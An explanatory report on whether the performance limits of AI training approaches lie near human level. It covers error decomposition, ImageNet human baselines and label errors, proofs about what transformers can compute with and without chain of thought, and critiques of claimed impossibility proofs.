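# Performance limits of AI training approaches, and whether they lie near human level

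## What a performance limit is, and what it means for one to lie near human level

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text or winning a game, and run an optimizer, an algorithm that changes the parameters in small steps to improve the network's performance on that objective. A performance limit is a bound on either the best result a training approach could reach in principle or the result it reaches in practice. Some people expect these limits to keep AI systems near human ability, while others expect them to lie well below it or far above it.

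In this report, a training approach is an architecture (the layout of the network's computations) together with its training objective, its source of data or reward, and the way people use the trained model. A recipe is one version of a training approach, with its optimizer, settings and data handling fixed. Training a network to predict text is an approach, and hundreds of recipes fall under it. A limit on one recipe is weak evidence of a limit on the approach, because a different optimizer or a cleaner data set might get past it. A system's attained performance is the score it reaches as actually trained and used.

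### The parts of the gap

A system that scores below 100% can lose points for several unrelated reasons. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave the split that learning theorists still use. Write $E(f)$ for the average error of a predictor $f$ on fresh data. The error of the predictor that comes out of training, $\tilde f_n$, is then a sum:

$$E(\tilde f_n) = E(f^*) + E_{app} + E_{est} + E_{opt}$$

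- $E(f^*)$ is the error of the best predictor of any kind. It is above zero whenever the data are partly random: nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. This is the irreducible error, or Bayes error.
- $E_{app}$, the approximation error, is the extra error of the best function that the chosen family of networks can represent. If an architecture cannot compute the right function at all, no amount of training removes this part.
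- $E_{est}$, the estimation error, comes from finite data. The function that fits $n$ training examples best is usually not the one that does best on fresh cases.
- $E_{opt}$, the optimization error, arises because the optimizer stops before it finds even the best fit to the training examples.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a trained network's error beyond the Bayes error to approximation, finite data and optimization. Much of the work it reviews proves upper bounds on each of these parts, so the error can be small even when the bound is large.

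The parts trade off against each other. A larger family of functions lowers approximation error but raises estimation error and takes longer to train. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish learning problems where examples are scarce from those where computing time is scarce. When time is scarce, stopping the optimizer early can improve the final result, because the time saved goes into processing more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using one random example at a time, is among the best methods for reaching low error on fresh data, even though it is among the worst for minimizing training error.

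Their equation ends at the trained predictor, which gives one answer to each input. But a language model's answer to a question depends on how the prompt is worded, whether the model may write out intermediate steps, how many attempts it gets and whether it can run code. So the gap also includes whatever the model could do but does not do under the test conditions. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, through prompting, sampling, tools or light training.

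### A worked example

Suppose a system scores 70% on a test on which human experts score 80%. Researchers have trained smaller versions with the same recipe and fitted a curve to their scores, which flattens out at 85%. This is the recipe's fitted asymptote, the score it should approach with unlimited resources. Suppose also that 3% of the answers in the test's key are wrong and the test has no other noise. A perfect system would lose those 3%, so the task maximum, the best score any system could reach, is 97%.

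| Stretch of the scale | Size | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 85% | 15 points | More compute, more data or a larger network, under the same recipe |
| 85% to 97% | 12 points | A different recipe or approach: another architecture, objective, optimizer, data source or source of reward |
| 97% to 100% | 3 points | Correcting the answer key |

Elicitation has no row of its own because it can affect both of the upper rows. The researchers fitted their curve using one way of prompting the model, and a better way might immediately raise both the 70% and the 85%.

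The experts' 80% falls inside the first stretch, so the recipe can pass them in principle. Whether anyone can afford the compute depends on how quickly performance approaches the asymptote. To get from 70% to 80%, the distance to the asymptote has to shrink from 15 points to 5. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance, this takes about 38 times the compute. If each tenfold increase removes only a tenth of the distance, it takes more than ten billion times the compute, and cost becomes the binding limit, meaning the one that stops progress first.

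Efficiency, meaning how little compute or data a recipe needs to reach a given score, changes that cost but may not change the 85%. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on one standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The wrong answers in the key also distort the human score. If they fall at random, experts who score 80% against the flawed key are right about 82% of the time. The maximum score is 97% only if the errors are unpredictable. A system that learned from data with the same mistakes could reproduce them and score higher than a system that was always right.

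Both complications have turned up in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test in computer vision. Its best-known version asks for the right label out of 1,000 categories. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts checked images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious and also images that it had passed. About 16% of the passed images had wrong labels too, which raised the estimate for the whole validation set from 6% to nearly 20%. Yet image classifiers were already scoring close to 90% at the time. If both figures are right, the classifiers must have been matching a good share of the wrong labels. (Some of those labels may be defensible, since many photographs show several things.)

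Harder tests can have more wrong answers in their keys. Developers often build them from questions that existing models fail, and a good model will fail a question if the answer in the key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human relabelling that about 36% of the labels in *ImageNet-Hard*, a test built this way, are wrong. A low score on such a test may therefore be mostly due to errors in the key.

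### Which humans, and under what conditions

"Human level" is a range. An ordinary adult, a working expert and the best living expert can score very differently on the same test, and each of them does better with more time, a reference library or a colleague. Suppose that in the worked example ordinary adults score 55%, the average expert 80%, the best expert 90%, and a panel of experts with books and an afternoon to work 95%. Whether the recipe that levels off at 85% counts as superhuman then depends on which of these scores it is compared with. In this report, the human range runs from an ordinary adult to the best living expert on the task, or 55% to 90% in this example.

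The most quoted human score in machine learning, a 5.1% error rate on ImageNet, shows how much depends on this choice. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the number to a single person.

That person took part in an experiment reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014). Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the experiment relied on two annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with 5.1% errors. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, made 6.8% errors on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with 12.0% errors, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of this annotator's errors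 came from overlooking the right category. The network therefore did worse than one trained annotator but made about half as many errors as the other, and the two annotators differed at least partly because one had practised for some hours more.

The annotators' error rates also depended on the conditions they worked under. They had a searchable list of categories with 13 example pictures for each, and they averaged about a minute per image, with several minutes for difficult breeds of dog. According to the published counts, the first annotator and GoogLeNet both failed on only 30 of the 1,500 images, so combining their answers would have given an error rate of 2% if the better answer were always chosen.

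*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate below the human baseline of 5.1%, and claimed this was the first published case of surpassing humans on this challenge. The paper added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognizing objects in general, but this caveat was repeated less often than the claim. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

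*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a more careful measurement five years after the claim. It accepted any label that applied to a picture, since about a fifth of the pictures had more than one. Five of the researchers trained for weeks and then labelled 2,000 images. On the original ImageNet images they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best network of the time scored 95.5%, higher than two of the five people and lower than the other three. All five did better than the networks of early 2015 that had supposedly overtaken humans.

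People and networks also differed in ways the average doesn't show. People lost most of their points on animals, which in ImageNet include 118 breeds of dog. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was right more than 99% of the time and the best network 95%. On a newer set of photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure, every network lost between 5 and 8 points and no person lost more than one. The sample was small, with five volunteers from one research group, and Shankar and colleagues warn that longer training might raise the human scores further.

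Hardt and Recht doubt that "human accuracy" is a definite quantity at all, because researchers tend to accept whatever number they get from an improvised protocol with some set of people. Even for reading handwritten digits, a 1991 study measured human error rates of 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37% in three experiments. The doubt seems right about single numbers, but it is a weaker objection to a range, provided that whoever uses the range says who the people were and what they were allowed to use.

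### Three claims and four mechanisms

Once a task and a human range are fixed, an approach's limit can be claimed to lie below, within or above that range. If it lies below, the approach never matches an ordinary adult on the task. If it lies within, the approach overtakes some people but never the best. If it lies above, systems can pass the best living expert and keep improving. In the worked example, the recipe's limit of 85% lies within the human range and the task maximum of 97% lies above it, so anyone who refers to "the limit" has to specify what it limits.

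If a system fairly scores 92% on the example test, the limit of its recipe must be above the best expert's 90%. We learn very little about the limit from a score of 70%, because the system may have reached it or may just need more data.

A single limit could fall within the human range by chance. If limits tended to fall there across many tasks, something would have to tie them to human ability, and there are four possible explanations.

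- Humans write the data. A system that learns to imitate what people have written may end up no better than the people who wrote it. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, lists this among the lines that people have drawn for language models, and considers it partly wrong already.
- Humans judge the reward. Developers train many systems to produce answers that human raters prefer. Raters cannot reliably reward an answer whose merit they cannot see, so training may push a system only as far as its judges can follow.
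- Humans set the tests. If people wrote every question and supplied every answer, a system that knows all the answers gets full marks, and so does one that knows a great deal more.
- Humans already do the task almost perfectly. People recognize essentially all the digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, and classifiers passed 99% on it in the early 2000s. Hardly any room is left above the human score.

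Of these mechanisms, human data and human judges would limit the system itself, while a human-made test, or a task that people have nearly mastered, limits only the score. The system may keep improving at things the test does not measure. Pilz and colleagues describe a related case, the practical ceiling, where performance still rises but the improvement is no longer useful. For example, recognizing rarer words does not make a voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands more useful.

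### Absolute limits in other fields

Engineers in some older fields can compare their designs with a theoretical limit instead of with human performance. An engine that turns heat into work cannot exceed the Carnot efficiency, $1 - T_c/T_h$, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can therefore convert at most half of its heat into work, whatever its design. Shannon's theorem sets a similar limit for communication. A channel of bandwidth $B$ with signal power $S$ and white Gaussian noise of power $N$ can carry at most $B \log_2(1 + S/N)$ bits per second with an arbitrarily low error rate.

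*Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) explains that a performance limit shows engineers how much improvement remains possible. A code that works within 0.0045 decibels of the Shannon limit needs only about 0.1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum, so its designers know that they are nearly finished. They can judge this without knowing how well people make themselves understood in a noisy room. Human performance can then be placed on the same scale, as a range of values at some measured distance from the limit. Before engineers had such a scale, they too compared machines with living things. The term "horsepower", for example, comes from James Watt's comparison of steam engines with draft horses.

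AI mostly lacks a scale of this sort. Carnot's and Shannon's results follow from a few premises about heat or noise that cover every possible engine or code. Varshney and colleagues point out that the parts of AI that learn from data seldom allow such a closed set of premises. The Bayes error is a fundamental limit in principle, but calculating it requires the true distribution of the data, for instance the exact probability of every next word in every text that anyone might write, which nobody knows. Researchers therefore rank systems on a fixed data set and often include a human score for reference. Unlike the Carnot limit, such a ranking may need to be replaced. In August 2019 the human entry stood fourth on the ranking for *GLUE*, a collection of language tasks, and the organizers already had a harder successor ready.

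Carlini makes the same point with an analogy to getting to the moon. Taller towers get closer to it, and hot-air balloons closer still, but we know from physics why neither can reach it. He knows of no comparable law for language models, only a series of lines that people expected the models not to cross. In March 2025 he still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth in what the models can do, though he wrote that he had no idea what.

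## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Learning systems in general have no counterpart to Carnot's law, but theorists have proved limits for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. These expressivity limits restrict which functions an architecture can compute, no matter how developers train it. They concern the approximation error in Bottou and Bousquet's sum.

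### How a transformer produces one token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a model computes a single token, roughly as follows.

1. The model converts each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its place in the text.
2. A layer updates all these vectors at once. Its attention step adds to each vector a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and the weights depend on what the vectors contain. A small network then transforms each vector separately.
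3. The following layers do the same with their own parameters.
4. The model computes the next token from the final vector at the last position.

Developers fix the number of layers before training, usually at a few dozen. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore passes through as many layers as a prompt of ten. The longer prompt takes far more arithmetic, but the extra arithmetic runs in parallel, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

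### The limit on a single pass

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to determine what a fixed number of parallel steps can achieve. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of their inputs. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps have to happen in sequence.

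TC$^0$ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same as the input length $n$ grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Without MAJORITY, the class shrinks to AC$^0$, whose circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. TC$^0$ circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, and add up a long list of them.

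Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer stays within TC$^0$ if the model stores each intermediate value in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. In such proofs, small constant-depth circuits imitate each part of a layer, using MAJORITY gates for the weighted averages. Since the number of layers is constant, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth. The precision assumption seems realistic, given that models use 16 or 32 bits per number. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program had allowed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) later extended the bound to precision far beyond practical use.

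Most theorists believe that TC$^0$ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of $n$, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the bound means that no transformer can, in a single pass, solve every system of linear equations or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar generates the sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the result concerns exact solutions for sufficiently large $n$, so a transformer may handle short inputs easily, and that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

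They also suggest that the limit results from the choice to make the transformer's computation so parallel. That choice lets developers train transformers at enormous scale, but any equally parallel architecture would probably have a similar limit.

### Tracking swaps among five objects

Suppose five objects are arranged in the order ABCDE, and you follow a list of swaps, each between two places. Swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCADE. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE, so you can't work out the final arrangement just by counting how often each swap occurs.

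One person working through the list needs $n$ steps for $n$ swaps. Many people could do it faster by combining neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, all pairs at the same time, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds this way and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with $n$, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

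Even a cleverer method would probably need more than a constant number of rounds. Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC$^1$, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like $\log n$. A constant-depth solution would therefore make TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ the same class, which few theorists expect. The similar-looking task of adding a long list of numbers modulo 7 is much easier, because the order doesn't matter.

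Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on both tasks. On the five-object task, models that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each step solved it, even with very few layers. A third group received the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but could not read them back while computing, and these models failed too. The extra training information was therefore not enough by itself, and the gain came from feeding results back into the model.

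### What written steps add

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes $T$ tokens performs $T$ passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for different numbers of steps.

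| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the five-object problem |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

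Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic number of steps is nearly useless. If a model writes $\log_2 n$ binary symbols, only $n$ different texts are possible. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one consistent with the model's own choices, so it needs no extra depth.

A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can compute things that its layers alone cannot. In Li and colleagues' construction, each token records the output of one gate, so $T$ tokens are enough to compute any circuit with $T$ gates. Merrill and Sabharwal instead have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape while reading and writing symbols. Because the transformer has no tape, it adds up the moves it has written so far to find the machine's current place, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the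 symbol written then. With no cap on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof of this for softmax attention, the kind developers use, at logarithmic precision.

The steps have to carry information. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been and did no better than when it answered directly.

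Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. The TC$^0$ bound applies to each of those tokens but not to the answer as a whole, which is limited by P and by the number of tokens the user will pay for. For an input of 1,000 tokens, $n^2$ steps require a million passes through the model and $n^3$ steps require a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably intractable.

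### Looping, padding and slowly growing depth

A looped transformer gets more steps in sequence without writing extra tokens, by sending its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that repetitions growing like $\log n$ are enough to solve the five-object problem at any length and to decide whether two points in a network are connected. Widening the layers instead works far worse, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

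Their construction also shows how much an ordinary transformer can do with a fixed number of layers. With 32 layers, as in the small open model OLMo 7B, and suitable parameters, it can handle sequences of up to 107 steps and networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, the figures are 440,000 steps and 2.1 billion points. By these figures, every four extra layers double the sequence length. The figures are guaranteed minimums, so other parameters might do better. In a large model, the theoretical limit on a single pass may therefore matter only for inputs longer than most people ever submit.

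Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which gives the model more room for parallel work but no more sequential steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a padded transformer that loops about $(\log n)^d$ times solves exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the class for circuits whose depth grows at that rate. If $d$ can be any number, this covers every problem that a parallel computer can solve quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the result depends on numerical precision. With a constant number of bits, the same models solve only the problems in AC$^d$, the corresponding class without MAJORITY gates.

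Chain of thought is probably more powerful than this much looping because it allows many more steps, but the model has to produce its tokens one by one. With an equal number of iterations, looping can be more powerful. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), loops can reproduce any deterministic computation that a chain of thought performs in the same number of iterations. However, *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites conditional proofs that chain of thought is better for approximate counting and sampling when the model chooses its tokens at random.

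Experiments also provide some support for looping. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an unlooped one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, although the unlooped model had more layers with separate parameters.

### Looking up one fact through another

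The TC$^0$ results depend on conjectures. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on them, though only for a single attention layer. The task is function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, a prompt might list everybody's mother and everybody's profession, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

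In a single layer, the position that produces the answer collects information from the whole prompt at once. The answer is the profession of one particular woman, but the layer collects this information before identifying her. To guarantee a correct answer, it would have to pass along the entire table of professions, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits for $n$ people and $n$ possible professions. A layer with $H$ attention heads (separate attention computations that run in parallel), each of which outputs $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, can pass along only $H(d+1)p$ bits. If that is less than $n \log_2 n$, two different tables must produce the same message, and the layer must answer some question incorrectly for one of the two tables.

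A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass along 198,144 bits, so the theorem begins to apply at roughly 14,000 people. For 100,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 29% on random tables and questions.

A transformer with two layers can answer this question, since the first layer can find the mother and the second can find her profession, but longer chains are still difficult. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to any fixed number of layers $L$, using a chain of lookups that grows with $L$. A single-layer transformer can also answer the original question if it writes down the mother's name first, although Peng and colleagues prove that it needs to write many tokens for a long chain of compositions.

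They suspected that multi-layer models have the same weakness, and gave anecdotal examples of language models failing on short lists. But those models had many layers, and the lists were far shorter than the theorem requires. The failures probably came more from how the models were trained than from limits on what the architecture can compute.

### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a much broader claim in *Hallucination Stations*. They argue that a language model must fail at any task that needs more operations than the model performs. The number of operations it performs grows like $N^2 d$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, whatever the prompt asks for. On their system, a small version of Llama performed about 109 billion operations for any prompt of 17 tokens. Their theorem states that a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably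 hallucinate" on tasks that take $n^3$ operations or more, where $n$ is smaller than $N$.

The premise is correct for a single pass, since nothing can finish a computation in fewer operations than it needs. But the theorem is about complete answers, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. One of the examples is a request to list every string of a given length. The list grows exponentially with that length, but so does the number of passes the model makes while writing it. There are about a million strings of 20 binary symbols. A model might well run out of room or make a mistake while listing them, and a person would need months to write them down, but neither would fail because a single step was too hard.

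Matrix multiplication, another of their examples, doesn't fit the theorem even for a single pass. The textbook method takes about $n^3$ operations for two $n \times n$ matrices. But a prompt containing the matrices has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so by Sikka and Sikka's own count the model performs at least $4n^4 d$ operations, more than the textbook method needs. Counting operations is also the wrong test, because a single pass is limited by the number of steps in sequence. Each entry of the product is a sum of products, and TC$^0$ circuits can compute all the entries in parallel.

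Sikka and Sikka briefly discuss reasoning models and doubt that extra tokens help, for two reasons. The first is that each step still has the same limited complexity. This is true, but the chain-of-thought theorems show that enough of these steps together can perform any computation in P, which includes tasks that take $n^3$ operations. The second is that the token budget is too small for many tasks. This is a better argument, but it concerns how much compute a model is given, which can change.

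Tools weaken the theorem further. An agent that can run code can write a ten-line program and let an ordinary processor do the $n^3$ operations, so the agent is no longer limited to the operations the model itself can perform. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and the same reasoning seems to apply to a model with a computer.

They also argue that agents cannot check each other's work, because checking is often as hard as solving. That is true of some problems, but checking is much easier for many others, such as matrix multiplication. Freivalds's algorithm uses random vectors to check the product of two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^2$ operations, with a small probability of missing an error. Their main example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which takes about $10^{17}$ comparisons if the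 checker tries every route. No person could make that many comparisons either, and a well-known dynamic programming method needs fewer than a billion operations.

### People also need paper

People who have to answer immediately also have few serial steps. Neurons take milliseconds to fire, so a person who answers within half a second has time for perhaps a hundred firings in sequence, close to the number of layers in a large model. Nobody could glance at a page of 1,000 swaps and name the final order. The comparison is imperfect because someone who hears the swaps read aloud can update the order after each one, and so gets more serial steps as the list gets longer. A transformer that takes in the same list in one pass has no more layers for the thousandth swap than for the first.

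A person with paper can write down the arrangement after every swap and finish the page in an hour or two, and a model with chain of thought can write down the same steps. So a single pass may do worse than a patient person with a pencil on long serial problems, but it should be compared with a person who answers at a glance. With chain of thought, the theoretical limit is everything in P, which is far more than any person could work through in a lifetime. People also fail at the harder problems that remain, such as finding exact solutions to arbitrarily large logic puzzles.

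The proofs also don't involve human data, human judges or human-made tests, so if an expressivity limit fell within the range of human ability, that would be a coincidence.

Cost is a more plausible obstacle for transformers than impossibility. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a forum post, argues this through an analogy with an industry built on insertion sort. Insertion sort can handle a list of any length but takes on the order of $N^2$ operations, while better methods take about $N \log N$. For a million items, that is a trillion operations against 20 million. Sceptics would be wrong to claim that the method could never sort a list of some particular length, but they could still be right that the money would run out. One commenter replied that language models don't need full generality to outperform people, because people rarely work out a truly new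 concept either.

### From what a transformer can express to what training finds

When theorists prove that a transformer can solve a problem, they usually construct the parameters by hand. Gradient descent may never find those parameters. In that case the model fails because of optimization error, even though its approximation error is zero.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass with the results of small trained transformers and large language models. No theory fitted all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy, which makes sense if training often misses solutions that exist. But some of the "hard" predictions were also wrong. Some theories, which assume that attention picks out exactly one position, imply that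 transformers cannot tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. Small transformers learned to do this with little difficulty, even on strings longer than those in training.

Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s in an input is odd, shows how a theory can predict a failure correctly but explain it wrongly. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity. The transformers of Altabaa and colleagues did fail at it, but they failed to fit even their training examples, which points to the optimizer. Parity lies within TC$^0$, but flipping any single symbol flips the answer, and according to one theory of learnability, transformers have trouble learning functions this sensitive to small changes. However, Li and colleagues report that a single layer was enough for parity in their experiments, so the barrier may come from certain recipes and not from the approach.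 Altabaa and colleagues also found that details mattered, as different tasks needed different ways of encoding a token's position before the models could handle longer inputs.

In other cases, training does find solutions that theory shows to exist. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard versions of the sequence-tracking problem for their 2025 paper, the depth the models needed grew like $\log n$, as predicted. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) goes further by proving that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search through training and can apply it to networks it has never seen. In depth-first search, the searcher follows one path through a network until it is blocked, then backs up to try another. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and covers one algorithm in a very small model. Nobody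 has a comparable proof for a language model trained on ordinary text.

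## Proofs and arguments about learning and unavoidable error

A network that can represent the right function still has to learn it from finite data in a reasonable time. Some researchers argue that AI must fall short of people because learning human behaviour from examples would take an astronomical amount of computation. Others have proved that a language model trained well on text will make some false statements, and still others argue that small errors must ruin any sufficiently long answer.

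### Learning human behaviour from examples

The most sweeping claim is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which presents a proof that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast for it to be feasible in practice. The proof involves an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, present or future.

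In the formal problem, called AI-by-Learning, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits and a behaviour is a string of $m$ bits. Out of all possible behaviours $B$, the set $B_s$ contains those that people might show in situation $s$. The engineer draws examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with behaviours, and has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

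$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. So the program only has to be slightly more human-like than a random choice. The engineer needs only a small probability of finding such a program, and the set-up guarantees that one exists.

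The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string $x$ with a bit $y$, along with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver must determine which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe the hardest of those problems have no fast general method.

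Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. It would also solve the puzzle:

1. Give the method the puzzle's examples, as if each $x$ were a situation and each $y$ a behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

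The puzzle has no fast solution, so the method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its capacities, such as language or perception. They call such systems "decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step of the proof, which takes its examples from an arbitrary mathematical puzzle instead of from people. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on the puzzle, and then there is no contradiction. The proof holds only if the method has to work for every distribution that a fast program can sample from, and building a human-like AI doesn't require that.

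To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet labels. The same proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet photographs, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealized conditions make the engineer's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. But the proof also requires success on distributions that have nothing to do with people, which makes the task harder in one respect.

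According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's comments online suggest one answer, which is that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. If human cognition is a fast computation, human behaviour belongs to this class. However, so do the outputs of cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable from examples. The restriction therefore doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

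The paper also accounts for the apparent success of existing systems. It predicts that they will look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, because they are wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still have a low error rate. There are $2^{1000}$ situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that errs in one out of every million of them is still wrong in exponentially many.

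The paper also claims that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This seems false for at least one kind of behaviour. If the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word, language models choose a plausible word far more often than a random choice from a large dictionary would. This counts against the claim about existing systems, though success at one length of text can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with $n$.

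Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms by hand, including ones whose outputs look random, and a learner that saw only the inputs and outputs might never work out the rule. But people do such calculations on paper, and the learning problem may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

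### Worst-case and typical-case hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some instances of it. It is hard in the typical case, or on average, if every fast method fails on a substantial share of the instances that come up. The second claim is much stronger and usually much harder to prove.

The standard example is satisfiability, the task of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The problem is NP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case if the usual conjectures are right. But if no clause has more than two variables, a simple method solves it quickly. NP-completeness therefore doesn't imply that a particular formula is hard, and Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues make the same kind of mistake about human behaviour.

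Worst-case results about learning are easy to find. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia prove that every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. This includes the algorithms that recognize faces and translate languages, which succeed because they have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, that suits their data. Convolutional networks, for example, are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

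Hirahara and Nanashima point out in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard definition of learnability is worst-case in two ways, because it requires a learner to succeed on all functions in a class and on all distributions of examples. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, they prove that NP is hard on average exactly when a certain learning problem is, namely estimating the length of the shortest program that fits the data well. Even a result of this type is about some distribution that comes from the mathematics, so to derive a limit on AI from it, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to show that it is one of the hard ones.

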